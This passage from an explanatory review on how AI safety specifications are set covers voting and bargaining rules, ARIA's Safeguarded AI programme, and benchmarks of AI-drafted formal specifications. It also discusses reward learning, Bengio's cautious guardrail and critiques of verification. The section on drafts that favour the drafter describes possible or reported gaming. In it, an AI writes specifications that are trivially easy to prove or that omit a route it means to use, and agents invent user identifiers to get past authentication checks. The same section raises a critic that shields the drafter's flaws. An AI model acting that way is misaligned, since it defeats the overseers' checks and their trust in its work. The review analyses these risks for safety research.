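The *median rule* picks the middle answer, the workers' 1 in 100,000. The result stays the same if the operator claims to want 1 in 10 or the residents ask for 1 in a billion. The residents could change it only by naming a limit more permissive than the workers', which would move the result further from what the residents want. The workers already get their first choice.

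This argument assumes that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each group has one favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that nobody can gain from misreporting under the median rule when preferences have this shape. He also showed that, among rules that use only people's favourites and treat everyone alike, only the median and versions of it with fixed extra votes resist misreporting. The assumption would fail if, for example, an operator liked a lenient limit best and a ban with compensation second, and disliked everything in between.

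The *strictest-party rule* adopts the most cautious answer, 1 in a million. It resists misreporting too, because it is equivalent to taking the median after adding two fixed votes for zero risk. Its drawback is that any group can veto the plant by insisting on zero risk, however much everyone else would benefit.

Neither rule considers how strongly people feel. *Bargaining solutions* do, by comparing what each party would gain from an agreement with what it would have without one. The best known, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the option for which the product of the parties' gains is highest. Suppose the three groups value each limit as follows, with zero meaning that they would be no better off than if the plant never opened:

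| Limit on the yearly chance of a fatal accident | Residents | Workers | Operator | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 120 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

Nash's solution is 1 in 10,000, which is no group's first choice. If the groups moved from there to the median, the operator would lose more than half of its gain and the others would gain only a little. The groups do not need a common unit of value, because doubling all the numbers in one group's column does not change which option wins.

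However, bargaining is easier to manipulate. If the residents pretend that a limit of 1 in 10,000 is worth only 1 to them, its product drops to 40, and the limit of 1 in 100,000, which they prefer, wins. The method also favours parties with less to gain from an agreement, such as an operator that has another site available.

The same three answers have now produced limits ranging from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in a million. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that different ways of aggregating preferences encode different normative priorities, and suggests that in high-stakes settings the choice of rule may need its own public or institutional justification. The limit also depends on who counts as a stakeholder. The model in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) leaves out the company that controls the AI system. Without the operator, the median in the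 example could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000.

### Several options and several minimum standards

The median rule works for a single number because the possible limits lie on a line. A specification for an AI system has many parts, and people's rankings of whole packages may not fit any order along a line. Suppose package A has strict limits on disasters, package B protects workers from injury, and package C has looser limits and a compensation fund. The residents rank them A, B, C; the workers rank them B, C, A; and the operator ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so for every package, a majority prefers another.

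Changing the voting rule does not entirely remove the difficulty. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces modern work on the subject to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. Arrow wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective one, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks A against B based only on how individuals rank A against B. With three or more options, the only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator. Practical voting methods give up at least one condition, so designers have to decide which matters least.

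Majorities can also impose risks on minorities. If 60 out of 100 people live upwind of a plant and want a permissive limit, the median limit will be permissive whatever the 40 who live downwind want. Dong and colleagues study rules that would let such a group block an option. In their model, people say which options they find acceptable and how they rank them, and society may consent to any number of options, including none. An option can fail if too few people accept it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

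Their rule for protecting minorities gives a group blocking power in proportion to its size. With ten candidate specifications, the 40 people downwind could block one that they all found unacceptable and ranked below at least seven of the others. A second version makes options with little support easier to block. Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets, which included elections, ethical evaluations of AI, and moral dilemmas. On every dataset, the rules that did not guarantee one of the three protections in theory also violated it in practice.

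Stakeholders could each set a minimum standard instead of ranking options. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) consider deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder accepts them. Sometimes a mixture of options meets every stakeholder's minimum when no single option does. In one of their examples, three stakeholders score three options, and every option falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum. Using the first option 25% of the time, the second 60% and the third 15% gives average scores of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, just above the stakeholders' minimums of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3.

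The method needs only yes-or-no answers to proposed mixtures, and if no acceptable mixture exists, it proves this. Choo and colleagues see such a proof as a reason to redesign the system or add safeguards rather than keep searching for a compromise. But they assume that people judge a mixture by its average score. A resident who accepts a proposal to use a risky operating mode a quarter of the time may still object strongly during the hours when it is running.

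### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, has funded research on these questions. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build "gatekeepers", systems that check the behaviour of other AI systems against a world model and a safety specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals on "sociotechnical integration", offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA wanted tools to help representative groups deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk, methods for bargaining over differences that discussion cannot resolve, and ways to find out what societal risk curves people want for high-stakes AI.

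ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six project teams. Markus Brill leads one on aggregating safety preferences, Aviv Ovadya one on deliberative specifications, and Cullen O'Keefe one on AI that follows the law. The other three work on formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety without revealing private information. Brill also co-wrote the paper by Dong and colleagues, which sets out when a group should be able to block an option. The paper takes the list of options as given, so somebody would still have to draft the specifications that people vote on.

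ARIA had also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for gatekeepers. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page marks this part of the programme as cancelled in a "strategic pivot". Ammann gives two reasons for the change in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. The first is that AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. The second is that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

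Both changes affect the case for public decision. The cancellation removed the intended user of the teams' decision-making procedures, since the 2024 call had suggested that the non-profit could adopt them. More importantly, a fair procedure can produce a specification that nobody has the power to enforce. Unless governments require powerful AI systems to pass through gatekeepers, a publicly agreed specification binds only the developers who volunteer. Ammann still treats legitimacy as an open problem for the programme, and hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The new focus on cybersecurity may make such specifications easier to reach at first, because most people agree that intruders should be kept out of computers.

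### Law as a source of specifications

Legislatures and courts have already settled many questions about acceptable behaviour, through procedures that most citizens recognise. Developers could take their specifications from the law instead of holding a new public debate for every system. Mobileye did something similar when it turned the legal duty of care into rules for following distance. Some laws translate easily into formal specifications, such as a speed limit, which is already an inequality.

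Many specifications set by public decision contain terms that lawmakers left open on purpose. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive interprets this to mean that an operator must adopt a reasonable safety measure unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To turn "grossly disproportionate" into a formula, an engineer needs a maximum ratio of cost to benefit.

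Suppose a new shut-off system would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths per year for 20 years, or 0.2 deaths in total. HSE's guidance valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, which makes the benefit £330,000. A system that costs £1 million is optional if the operator must spend up to twice the benefit, but compulsory if the operator must spend up to ten times the benefit. The guidance assumes that this multiple is at least 1 in the tolerable region and mentions a suggested maximum of 10. It states that nobody has established how the multiple should rise with the risk, and allows inspectors to increase it if there is a hospital nearby or many children live in the area.

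The open wording lets the same duty cover sites that lawmakers did not foresee, and lets it become stricter as technology improves. HSE expects good practice to keep improving and operators to keep up. An engineer who writes a factor of 3 into a specification removes this flexibility and makes a decision that Parliament left to regulators and courts. Engineers could partly address this by using the strictest plausible reading everywhere, such as a factor of 10, and accepting that some of the money will buy very little safety. Another partial remedy is for the specification to expire after a few years, so that regulators have to reconsider the number.

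*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes teaching autonomous systems to follow the law as partly a specification problem and partly a social one, because somebody has to define the role of AI systems in existing legal systems. The law may also provide little guidance on new kinds of harm. For example, if a legislature has never considered how a chatbot should speak to a lonely person, engineers have no legislative decision on that question to formalise.

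### Objections to public decision

Most people cannot read temporal logic, and some experts doubt that the public can understand even the risks. Writing about nuclear power, HSE reported that many experts had thought quantified risk too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp, while others claimed that most people would rather believe there was no risk. HSE disagreed and argued that the public should have an accurate account of industrial risks and how operators control them.

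Participants can influence a formula without choosing it themselves. An organiser could tell them that accidents with 50 or more deaths may happen at most once in 5,000 years, and ask how rare accidents with 1,000 deaths should be. If they say once in 500,000 years, they want the frequency to fall by a factor of 100 while the number of deaths rises by a factor of 20. An engineer can then calculate the slope as −log 100 / log 20, or about −1.5. This works well for a few numbers but is much harder for a long specification, in which a small change to one definition can alter what the numbers mean. Somebody then has to check that the finished formula still matches what people said.

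*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI systems should help large groups deliberate about such choices. It concedes that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and does not yet show that the methods work reliably elsewhere. AI can also persuade people or make their views more alike. An AI developer that ran the deliberation about its own safety limits would have a conflict of interest.

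Another objection is that the people at risk may have no part in the decision. Canvey Island had a known population, which members of Parliament could represent. A system that designs molecules could endanger people in every country, including people not yet born. A voting rule that protects minorities does not protect people who have no vote. Organisers can appoint representatives for them, but those representatives have to guess what they would accept. HSE notes that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or for the fear of affecting future generations irreversibly. The objection applies at least as strongly to engineers who set limits alone, since they usually consult even fewer people.

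Agreement also doesn't make a specification correct, because people can agree on which effects are acceptable and still be wrong about which effects a system that meets the specification will have. Suppose all three groups accept a limit of 1 in 100,000 on fatal accidents at the chemical plant, and the engineers define a fatal accident as one that kills somebody on the site. A gas release that killed only residents in their homes would not count toward the limit those residents voted for.

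## Specifications drafted or learned by AI

Supporters of AI-drafted specifications hope that AI systems will help both by writing specifications and by asking people what they should cover. In the chemical plant example, a language model could have drafted the definition of a fatal accident from a record of the discussion and asked the residents whether a death at home should count. This proposal corresponds to Level 5 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, where AI systems write the parts of a specification and humans audit them. In a related proposal, an AI system learns what people want from data about their choices and judgements, while tracking its remaining uncertainty.

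### From plain language to a formula

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title term to mean the automatic translation of what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. The article is about software, which AI agents now write faster than people can review. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, some users would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, while others would expect 1, 3, 4 because they want every repeated number gone. A language model will choose one reading and produce code that looks right either way. A formula shows which reading was chosen. For example, "the output contains exactly those numbers that occur once in the input" fits 1, 3, 4 but not 1, 2, 3, 4.

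Lahiri arranges specifications by how much they cover:

- A **test** gives one input and the output that the user expects for it.
- A **code contract** is a condition that the program checks while it runs.
- A **logical contract** is a condition that a verifier proves for every possible input.
- A **domain-specific language** is a notation for one kind of task. A specification in it is so complete that a compiler can generate the program from it.

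Guaranteed-safe AI mostly needs logical contracts, but anyone who knows what they want can judge a test. Lahiri and others developed TiCoder, a system that uses tests to find out what a user means. The user describes a function in ordinary language, and a language model writes several candidate programs along with some tests. TiCoder prioritizes tests on which the candidates produce different outputs, since these point to an ambiguity in the request. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each test, and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the approved tests.

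In one example, the user wants the elements that two lists share. TiCoder proposes that the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. By answering "no", the user decides that the output should not repeat elements, which the request left open. In a small controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they reported less mental effort with it. The study used short benchmark problems and measured whether developers could recognise correct code, which is easier than recognising an adequate safety specification.

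Language models can also write *postconditions*, which are conditions that a program's output must meet. When researchers tested this on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, the postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that the older tool Daikon had missed. Daikon infers conditions by observing a program as it runs, so it can describe only what the program does, whereas a language model can start from a description of what the program should do. Because the postconditions still missed most of the bugs, they are a useful extra check but a poor substitute for a full specification.

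The most complete example Lahiri reports is 3DGen, in which several AI agents translate the published standards for network protocols into a domain-specific language. A verified compiler then turns the result into a parser, a program that reads incoming messages. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. Protocol standards are an unusually good starting point because they are written to be precise. A resident's instruction that a robot should "be careful" gives the AI much less information.

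ARIA's programme is funding work on tools for larger specifications. Ammann argues that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to examine those most carefully. *Authoring* tools would let people and AI systems write specifications together, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formulas. *Elicitation* tools would help stakeholders work out what they want, even if their knowledge is tacit or spread across several people. *Auditing* tools would reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. At the chemical plant, an elicitation tool might ask residents which deaths should count. An auditing tool might describe a gas release that kills only people at home and show that the draft formula doesn't count it as an accident.

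### How good the drafts are

To score a drafted specification, researchers need something to compare it with. The benchmarks VERINA and CLEVER provide this, and both are written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. VERINA scores code, specifications and proofs separately. For each task, it supplies examples of correct and incorrect outputs, and a good specification should accept all the correct ones and reject all the incorrect ones. CLEVER tests whether a draft agrees with a reference specification hidden from the model.

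Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, ran the language model GPT-5.6 Sol on 189 tasks from VERINA and 161 from CLEVER. They used four set-ups with different prompts, output formats and retry limits. Lean accepted between 69% and 96% of the attempts as well-formed, depending on the set-up and the benchmark. This shows only that the formulas obeyed the rules of the language, and a well-formed formula can still state the wrong condition.

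The examples in VERINA should have shown how many drafts stated the right condition, but the evaluation software often failed:

| Set-up (189 VERINA tasks each) | Well-formed drafts | Passed all examples | Evaluation software failed | No clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 161 | 29 | 127 | 33 |
| VERINA's prompts | 173 | 0 | 165 | 24 |
| CLEVER's prompts | 173 | 95 | 11 | 83 |
| LeanAide, a translation tool | 181 | 61 | 54 | 74 |

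The scores leave the quality of the drafts largely unknown. The zero for VERINA's own prompts does not measure draft quality, because every failed test in that row involved a software error. The best row is the most informative, since the software rarely failed there. About half of its drafts passed all the examples, but many of the others might be correct too. Nair and colleagues found no confirmed case in which a draft accepted a wrong output or rejected a right one. They also warn that passing a handful of examples does not prove that a specification is correct in general.

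Automated comparison of a draft with a reference can miss even an obvious equivalence. Nair and colleagues had software search for proofs that each draft was logically equivalent to its reference. It found proofs for at most four VERINA tasks in any set-up, and for none of the CLEVER tasks. For a program that adds x and y, one draft required the output to equal x + y, while the reference required the output minus x minus y to equal 0. The software found no proof, although the two conditions are equivalent.

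The reference specification may also be wrong. CLEVER's specification for the area of a triangle restricts the answer only when the base is zero, because a condition covers more of the formula than it should. For a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 3, a program could return an area of 999 and still meet the specification. The model's draft correctly required 3, but the model would have had to copy the mistake to get a perfect benchmark score.

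Nair and colleagues also wrote some faulty specifications themselves to see which errors the usual scores miss. Besides its postcondition, a contract has a *precondition*, which states the inputs it covers. In their example, the program's task was to return any integer y larger than its input x. They kept the correct postcondition, y > x, but replaced the precondition with "false". No input meets that precondition, so every program satisfies the contract. The postcondition still received perfect scores for accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. A household robot's specification would have the same flaw if it required gentle movements only in rooms with no people. The experiment did not measure how often language models make this mistake.

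Evidence from a wider range of tasks is older. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for agents built on language models. In several studies, leading models wrote grammatical temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often failed to capture the intended property. The review's figures on whether outputs had the intended meaning come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate task descriptions into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid planning problems in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its answers matched the intended problem. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

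These percentages are a poor guide to current systems. They come from a single benchmark and a model released in 2024, and Dantas and colleagues give them their lowest rating for certainty, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. A planning problem also describes a task to complete rather than a limit on harm. The gap between grammatical and correct output is a more durable finding, because a machine can check grammar instantly but has no comparable check for meaning.

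Researchers have reduced the gap, but not closed it, by having the model ask the user about ambiguous requirements or by splitting long requirements into simpler parts. Dantas and colleagues found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains.

### Whether people can audit the drafts

The proposal relies on human auditors to catch the AI's mistakes, but they can miss errors even in very short specifications. Lahiri describes a case in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required that every element of the result occur in both inputs and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but an empty list satisfies it because it doesn't require the result to include all the common elements.

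Automated tests exposed the omission by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions. Across the whole set, these tests found three specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. Experts reading a formula tend to check whether its stated requirements are right. Missing requirements are harder to notice because the experts have to think of them themselves.

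Shorter specifications would be easier to audit. Language models can write *class invariants*, properties that must always hold for a whole module of a program, and Lahiri estimates that a single well-chosen one can replace hundreds of conditions on individual functions. But auditors still have to check the parts of a specification together, because rules that are sensible on their own may conflict, as they can for self-driving cars.

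Most of the results so far concern small, self-contained functions. Lahiri lists scaling to real systems as an open problem, and asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. Checking a household robot's specification would also require knowledge of the home and the people in it, and no programming benchmark tests for that knowledge.

### Why choices do not reveal one reward function

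People could let an AI system infer their preferences from their behaviour instead of writing those preferences down themselves. In *reward learning*, researchers assume that a person's preferences fit a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and estimate that function from data. A verifier might then be able to prove that a system respects the preferences the function represents. However, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, most sources of data fit more than one reward function, even with infinite data.

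Suppose a household robot learns from a human carer. Every evening, the carer carries dinner past the resident's chair. Squeezing past would save 10 seconds but has a 1% chance of bumping the resident, so the carer always takes the long way round. Let b be the number of seconds the carer would give up to avoid one bump. The long way is better if

0.01 × b > 10

which means that b is greater than 1,000. The carer might have a b of 2,000 or of 1,000,000. Ten more years of dinners would not help the robot tell which, because the carer would make the same choice in both cases.

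The difference matters when the robot faces a new choice. One evening, furniture blocks part of the long route, and squeezing past would save 60 seconds. If b is 2,000, the risk of a bump is equivalent to a delay of 20 seconds, so the robot should squeeze past. If b is 1,000,000, the risk is equivalent to a delay of 10,000 seconds, so the robot should go round. Watching the carer make this choice would show whether b is above or below 6,000. That narrows the range, but the robot will keep facing choices it has never seen the carer make.

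The robot also has to assume something about how the carer makes decisions. If the carer mistakenly believes that the chance of a bump is 10%, going round shows only that b is greater than 100. If the carer is following a habit, the detour may show nothing about b. Dalrymple and colleagues report that many reward-learning methods are highly sensitive to such assumptions. They add that people usually can't interpret a learned reward model, so outsiders couldn't read and challenge it as they can a written specification.

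A learned reward also needs an upper limit to serve as a safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then stop optimising for it. A robot that earned more reward for every additional minute of tidiness would never reach that point.

One response is to include the robot's uncertainty about what people want in the problem it has to solve. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* treats the person and the AI system as players in a game who share a reward function that only the person knows. The AI system can then do well by asking questions and learning from corrections. For example, the robot might ask the carer whether it should squeeze past when the other route is blocked. But it still has to infer preferences from what people say and do, so many of the difficulties of reward learning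 remain.

### A cautious rule for several candidates

If the data fit several specifications, a developer can keep all of them and weight each by its plausibility. Definition 3.1 allows this, since a guarantee may use a probability distribution over specifications. The developer then needs a rule for what the system may do when the specifications conflict.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action just before the system takes it, and blocking any action whose risk of harm is too high. Each candidate theory covers both how the world works and what counts as harm, and starts with a *prior* weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to the data, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

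They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the majority can outvote the member who is right. If it adopts the highest estimate, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate, but a single alarmist can block everything.

Suppose the household robot wants to carry hot soup past the resident's chair, and the developer will allow at most a 5% chance of harm. Three candidate specifications agree on what is likely to happen but differ on what counts as harm:

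| What counts as harm | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injury that needs treatment | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Any injury | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Any injury or fright | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to an average risk of about 0.03, which is under the limit, so a robot that goes by the average may carry the soup. The worst case is 0.5, ten times the limit, so a robot that follows the most cautious candidate must serve dinner another way.

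Bengio and colleagues derive two rules that take plausibility into account without simply averaging. One applies when the data are independent samples from an unchanging source. It selects the candidate with the largest product of weight and harm probability, and uses that candidate's harm probability as the estimate of the risk. In the example, it selects the specification that counts fright, so it blocks the soup. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the true risk will be no higher than this estimate. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, and it assumes that no two theories make the same predictions about the data.

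Their other rule allows the source of the data to change over time, as it will when a robot's own actions affect what it observes. It ranks the candidates from the highest weight to the lowest, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. It then keeps candidate n if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The estimate of the risk is the highest harm probability among the candidates that remain. For the soup, the result depends on α:

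| Value of α | Candidates that remain | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | All three | 0.5 | Block |
| Above 0.05, up to about 0.26 | Both that count only injuries | 0.02 | Allow |
| Above about 0.26 | Only injuries that need treatment | 0.001 | Allow |

The theorem's guarantee depends on α, the prior weight p of the true theory, and the chance of failure δ that the developer will accept. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the estimate, however long the system runs. If the three candidates started with equal weights, p is 1/3. To allow the soup, the developer needs an α above 0.05, and therefore a δ above 0.15. The theorem then gives less than 85% confidence that the estimates will always be high enough. For 99% confidence, the developer has to set α below about 0.0033 and keep almost every candidate.

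More data will not always distinguish the candidate theories, because Bayes' rule never changes the relative weights of two theories that give the same probability to everything the robot observes. The robot can't tell a b of 2,000 from one of 1,000,000 by watching a carer's dinner routine, so its preference between them will always come from the prior. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar pair of theories, one based on the harm that occurs and the other on the harm that somebody records. The two agree as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the cautious rule is likely to keep both, so the system could avoid tampering with the records if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

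The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior weight above zero. If losing the habit of walking to the kitchen would harm the resident most, and no candidate includes this harm, a small α will not protect her from it.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simple game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions and received a reward each time, but if a reward exceeded a threshold, the agent died and the game ended. The agent had to infer from earlier rewards which actions were dangerous. The cautious rule rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the rule rejected few actions and the agent often died. For values in between, the cautious rule performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

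Even with perfect information about what counts as harm, a guardrail can fail if its risk limit is badly chosen. Some agents had a guardrail that used the true risks, but they still often died when the limit per action was 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives about a 93% chance of dying at some point.

People therefore still have to decide how cautious to be, by choosing the limit, α, the list of candidates and their starting weights. The developer also has to decide what the weights mean. A weight of 0.05 could mean that there is a 5% chance that fright is a harm, or that one resident in twenty considers it one. If it reflects disagreement among residents, no amount of data will show which of them is right, and the decision should be made through the voting and bargaining procedures that public decision-making requires.

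Using the rule with powerful AI systems would be much harder than in a game. There would be too many theories to list, so neural networks would have to estimate the weights and search for cautious theories, and their estimates could be wrong. Some simple theories may also fit all the data yet classify harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a human mentor demonstrate safe behaviour so that the system can rule out such theories. They leave both problems open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper on whether a "Scientist AI" could be a safer path than superintelligent agents, cites their work.

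### Drafts that favour the drafter

An AI system that drafts specifications may learn to write ones that are easy to prove. A contract with the precondition "false", for example, is the easiest of all to prove but offers no protection. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a training method that could encourage this behavior. One model translates mathematical statements into formal ones, another tries to prove them, and the successful translations become training data. If only proof counted, the translator could do well by producing trivial statements. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also require a formal statement to be useful for proving other statements, as its informal counterpart is. Safety specifications have no obvious equivalent of that test.

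More troublingly, an AI system might draft specifications that favour itself. If it writes the limits on its own access to a computer network, it might leave out a route that it intends to use. The benchmarks can't detect this bias because they test definitions such as the area of a triangle, where leniency wouldn't benefit the model. We don't know whether current models would do this, but an auditor who misses an accidental omission would probably miss a deliberate one too.

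An AI system can also exploit a specification that it did not write. Bengio and colleagues ask how to keep an agent from learning to find loopholes in the model that estimates its risks. In a study by Dantas and colleagues, software blocked up to 94% of agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the software blocked one route, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication checks. The study covered only two models and one kind of task, but it illustrates why a draft specification that seems adequate for a cooperative system may fail for one that keeps looking for ways around it.

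Dalrymple and colleagues reply that better AI will also make specifications easier to get right, because AI systems can criticise drafts and find cases where two drafts differ. Suppose one draft for the household robot limits its arm's speed and another limits the force of any contact. An AI critic could describe an arm that moves slowly but presses hard on the resident's hand, which the first draft permits and the second forbids. The resident can say which draft is right without reading either formula, much as TiCoder's users settle an ambiguity by judging one test.

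Automated checks can also improve the training of AI systems. Lahiri describes Auto-Verus, which tests whether AI-written specifications accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones, and uses the results to filter its training data. This filtering removes some of the reward for writing specifications that are merely easy to prove. Other tools, such as *claimcheck*, compare a draft specification with the requirements it is based on.

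Using a critic to check a drafted specification works best if the critic is independent of the drafter. Dantas and colleagues point out that a model that generates an unsafe plan may also justify it when asked to review it. Two models trained on similar data could overlook the same things, and a critic with the same interests as the drafter would have a reason not to report flaws. Developers can use models from different companies and reward the critics for every flaw that a person confirms. But comparing drafts can expose an issue only if at least one draft covers it. If both drafts define a fatal accident as a death on the site, the comparison won't show that they leave out residents killed at home.

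## The case that harm cannot be formally specified

Counting deaths at home would fix the definition of a fatal accident at the chemical plant. Sceptics doubt that engineers could ever finish making such fixes to a general definition of harm. Critics of verification made a version of this argument in the 1970s about programs that only had to compute a result.

### What a proof compares

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes and use the result in their own work, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proof of an ordinary program. Proof checkers have since weakened this objection, because a small program can now check a proof that no human reads. But they also argued that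 the step from what people informally want to a formal text cannot itself be formal. That point still stands, and Lahiri reached it again in 2024.

*Limits of Correctness in Computers* (1985), by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, contains the best-known example for this argument. In October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The radar had detected its own signals bouncing off the rising moon, a possibility its designers had not thought of.

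A verifier could have proved that the Thule system raised the alarm exactly when it received echoes of a certain kind. The proof would still have been valid on the night the rising moon set off the alarm, because the specification would have covered only echoes, not whether missiles caused them. Smith argued that every program depends on a model that leaves out most of the world, while the machine that runs it acts on the world as it is. A proof of correctness compares two descriptions, the program and the specification, and both can omit the same thing. He wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

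James Fetzer, also a philosopher, went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, so only observation can support claims about what it will do. Many computer scientists reacted angrily, and some replied that no competent verifier had ever claimed otherwise.

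Fetzer's point also applies to bridges. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge from a model, and people have good reason to cross it because engineers know when the model is reliable. Smith's argument is more troubling for harm. Everyone agrees on what it means for a bridge to fall down, but people may disagree about whether a harm has occurred even when they have seen everything that happened.

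### Objections to guaranteed-safe AI

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, applies the older argument to the proposals of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. His example of verification at its best is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. In an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

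Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI accept that their guarantees concern a model, but reply that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge.

This reply works for temperatures, which engineers can measure, but Dickson's objection concerns DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for proofs that, for a given sequence, the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". Dickson answers that someone would first have to specify fully what counts as harm. A sequence might encode a new virus, or it might do damage when inserted into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Even for viruses alone, he thinks a precise prediction would require simulating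 a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes the same complaint about Tegmark and Omohundro in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

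Supporters reply that one can show that a virus cannot infect someone without predicting how ill it would make them. They suggest comparing every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling only the tiny patch of membrane where the two meet. If no pair of proteins can let the virus into a cell, the virus's sequence passes. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and supporters admit that current tools cannot run it.

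This is a good answer to the demand for whole-body simulation, but it replaces "harmless" with "cannot enter a human cell". The test does not cover Dickson's example of a sequence inserted with CRISPR, and it would pass a virus that destroys wheat. A commenter on Dickson's post objects that he attacks the most ambitious form of the proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a narrower synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens. That device escapes Dickson's objection, but somebody still has to decide what goes on the list, as the earlier example of the synthesizer's protected list showed.

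Dickson's other main example is misinformation. A chatbot's developer cannot know whether a user will post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to one person, and so cannot know whose beliefs to model. Misinformation is also hard to define, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. The supporters who have answered Dickson largely agree with him on this point. They consider language too open a domain for formal specification and do not think their approach is promising for chatbots, so the remaining dispute is about machines and infrastructure. They would use the approach where the science is solid and individual human choices matter less, such as in electricity grids and supply chains, and they hope that many narrow applications will together cover a wide range of uses.

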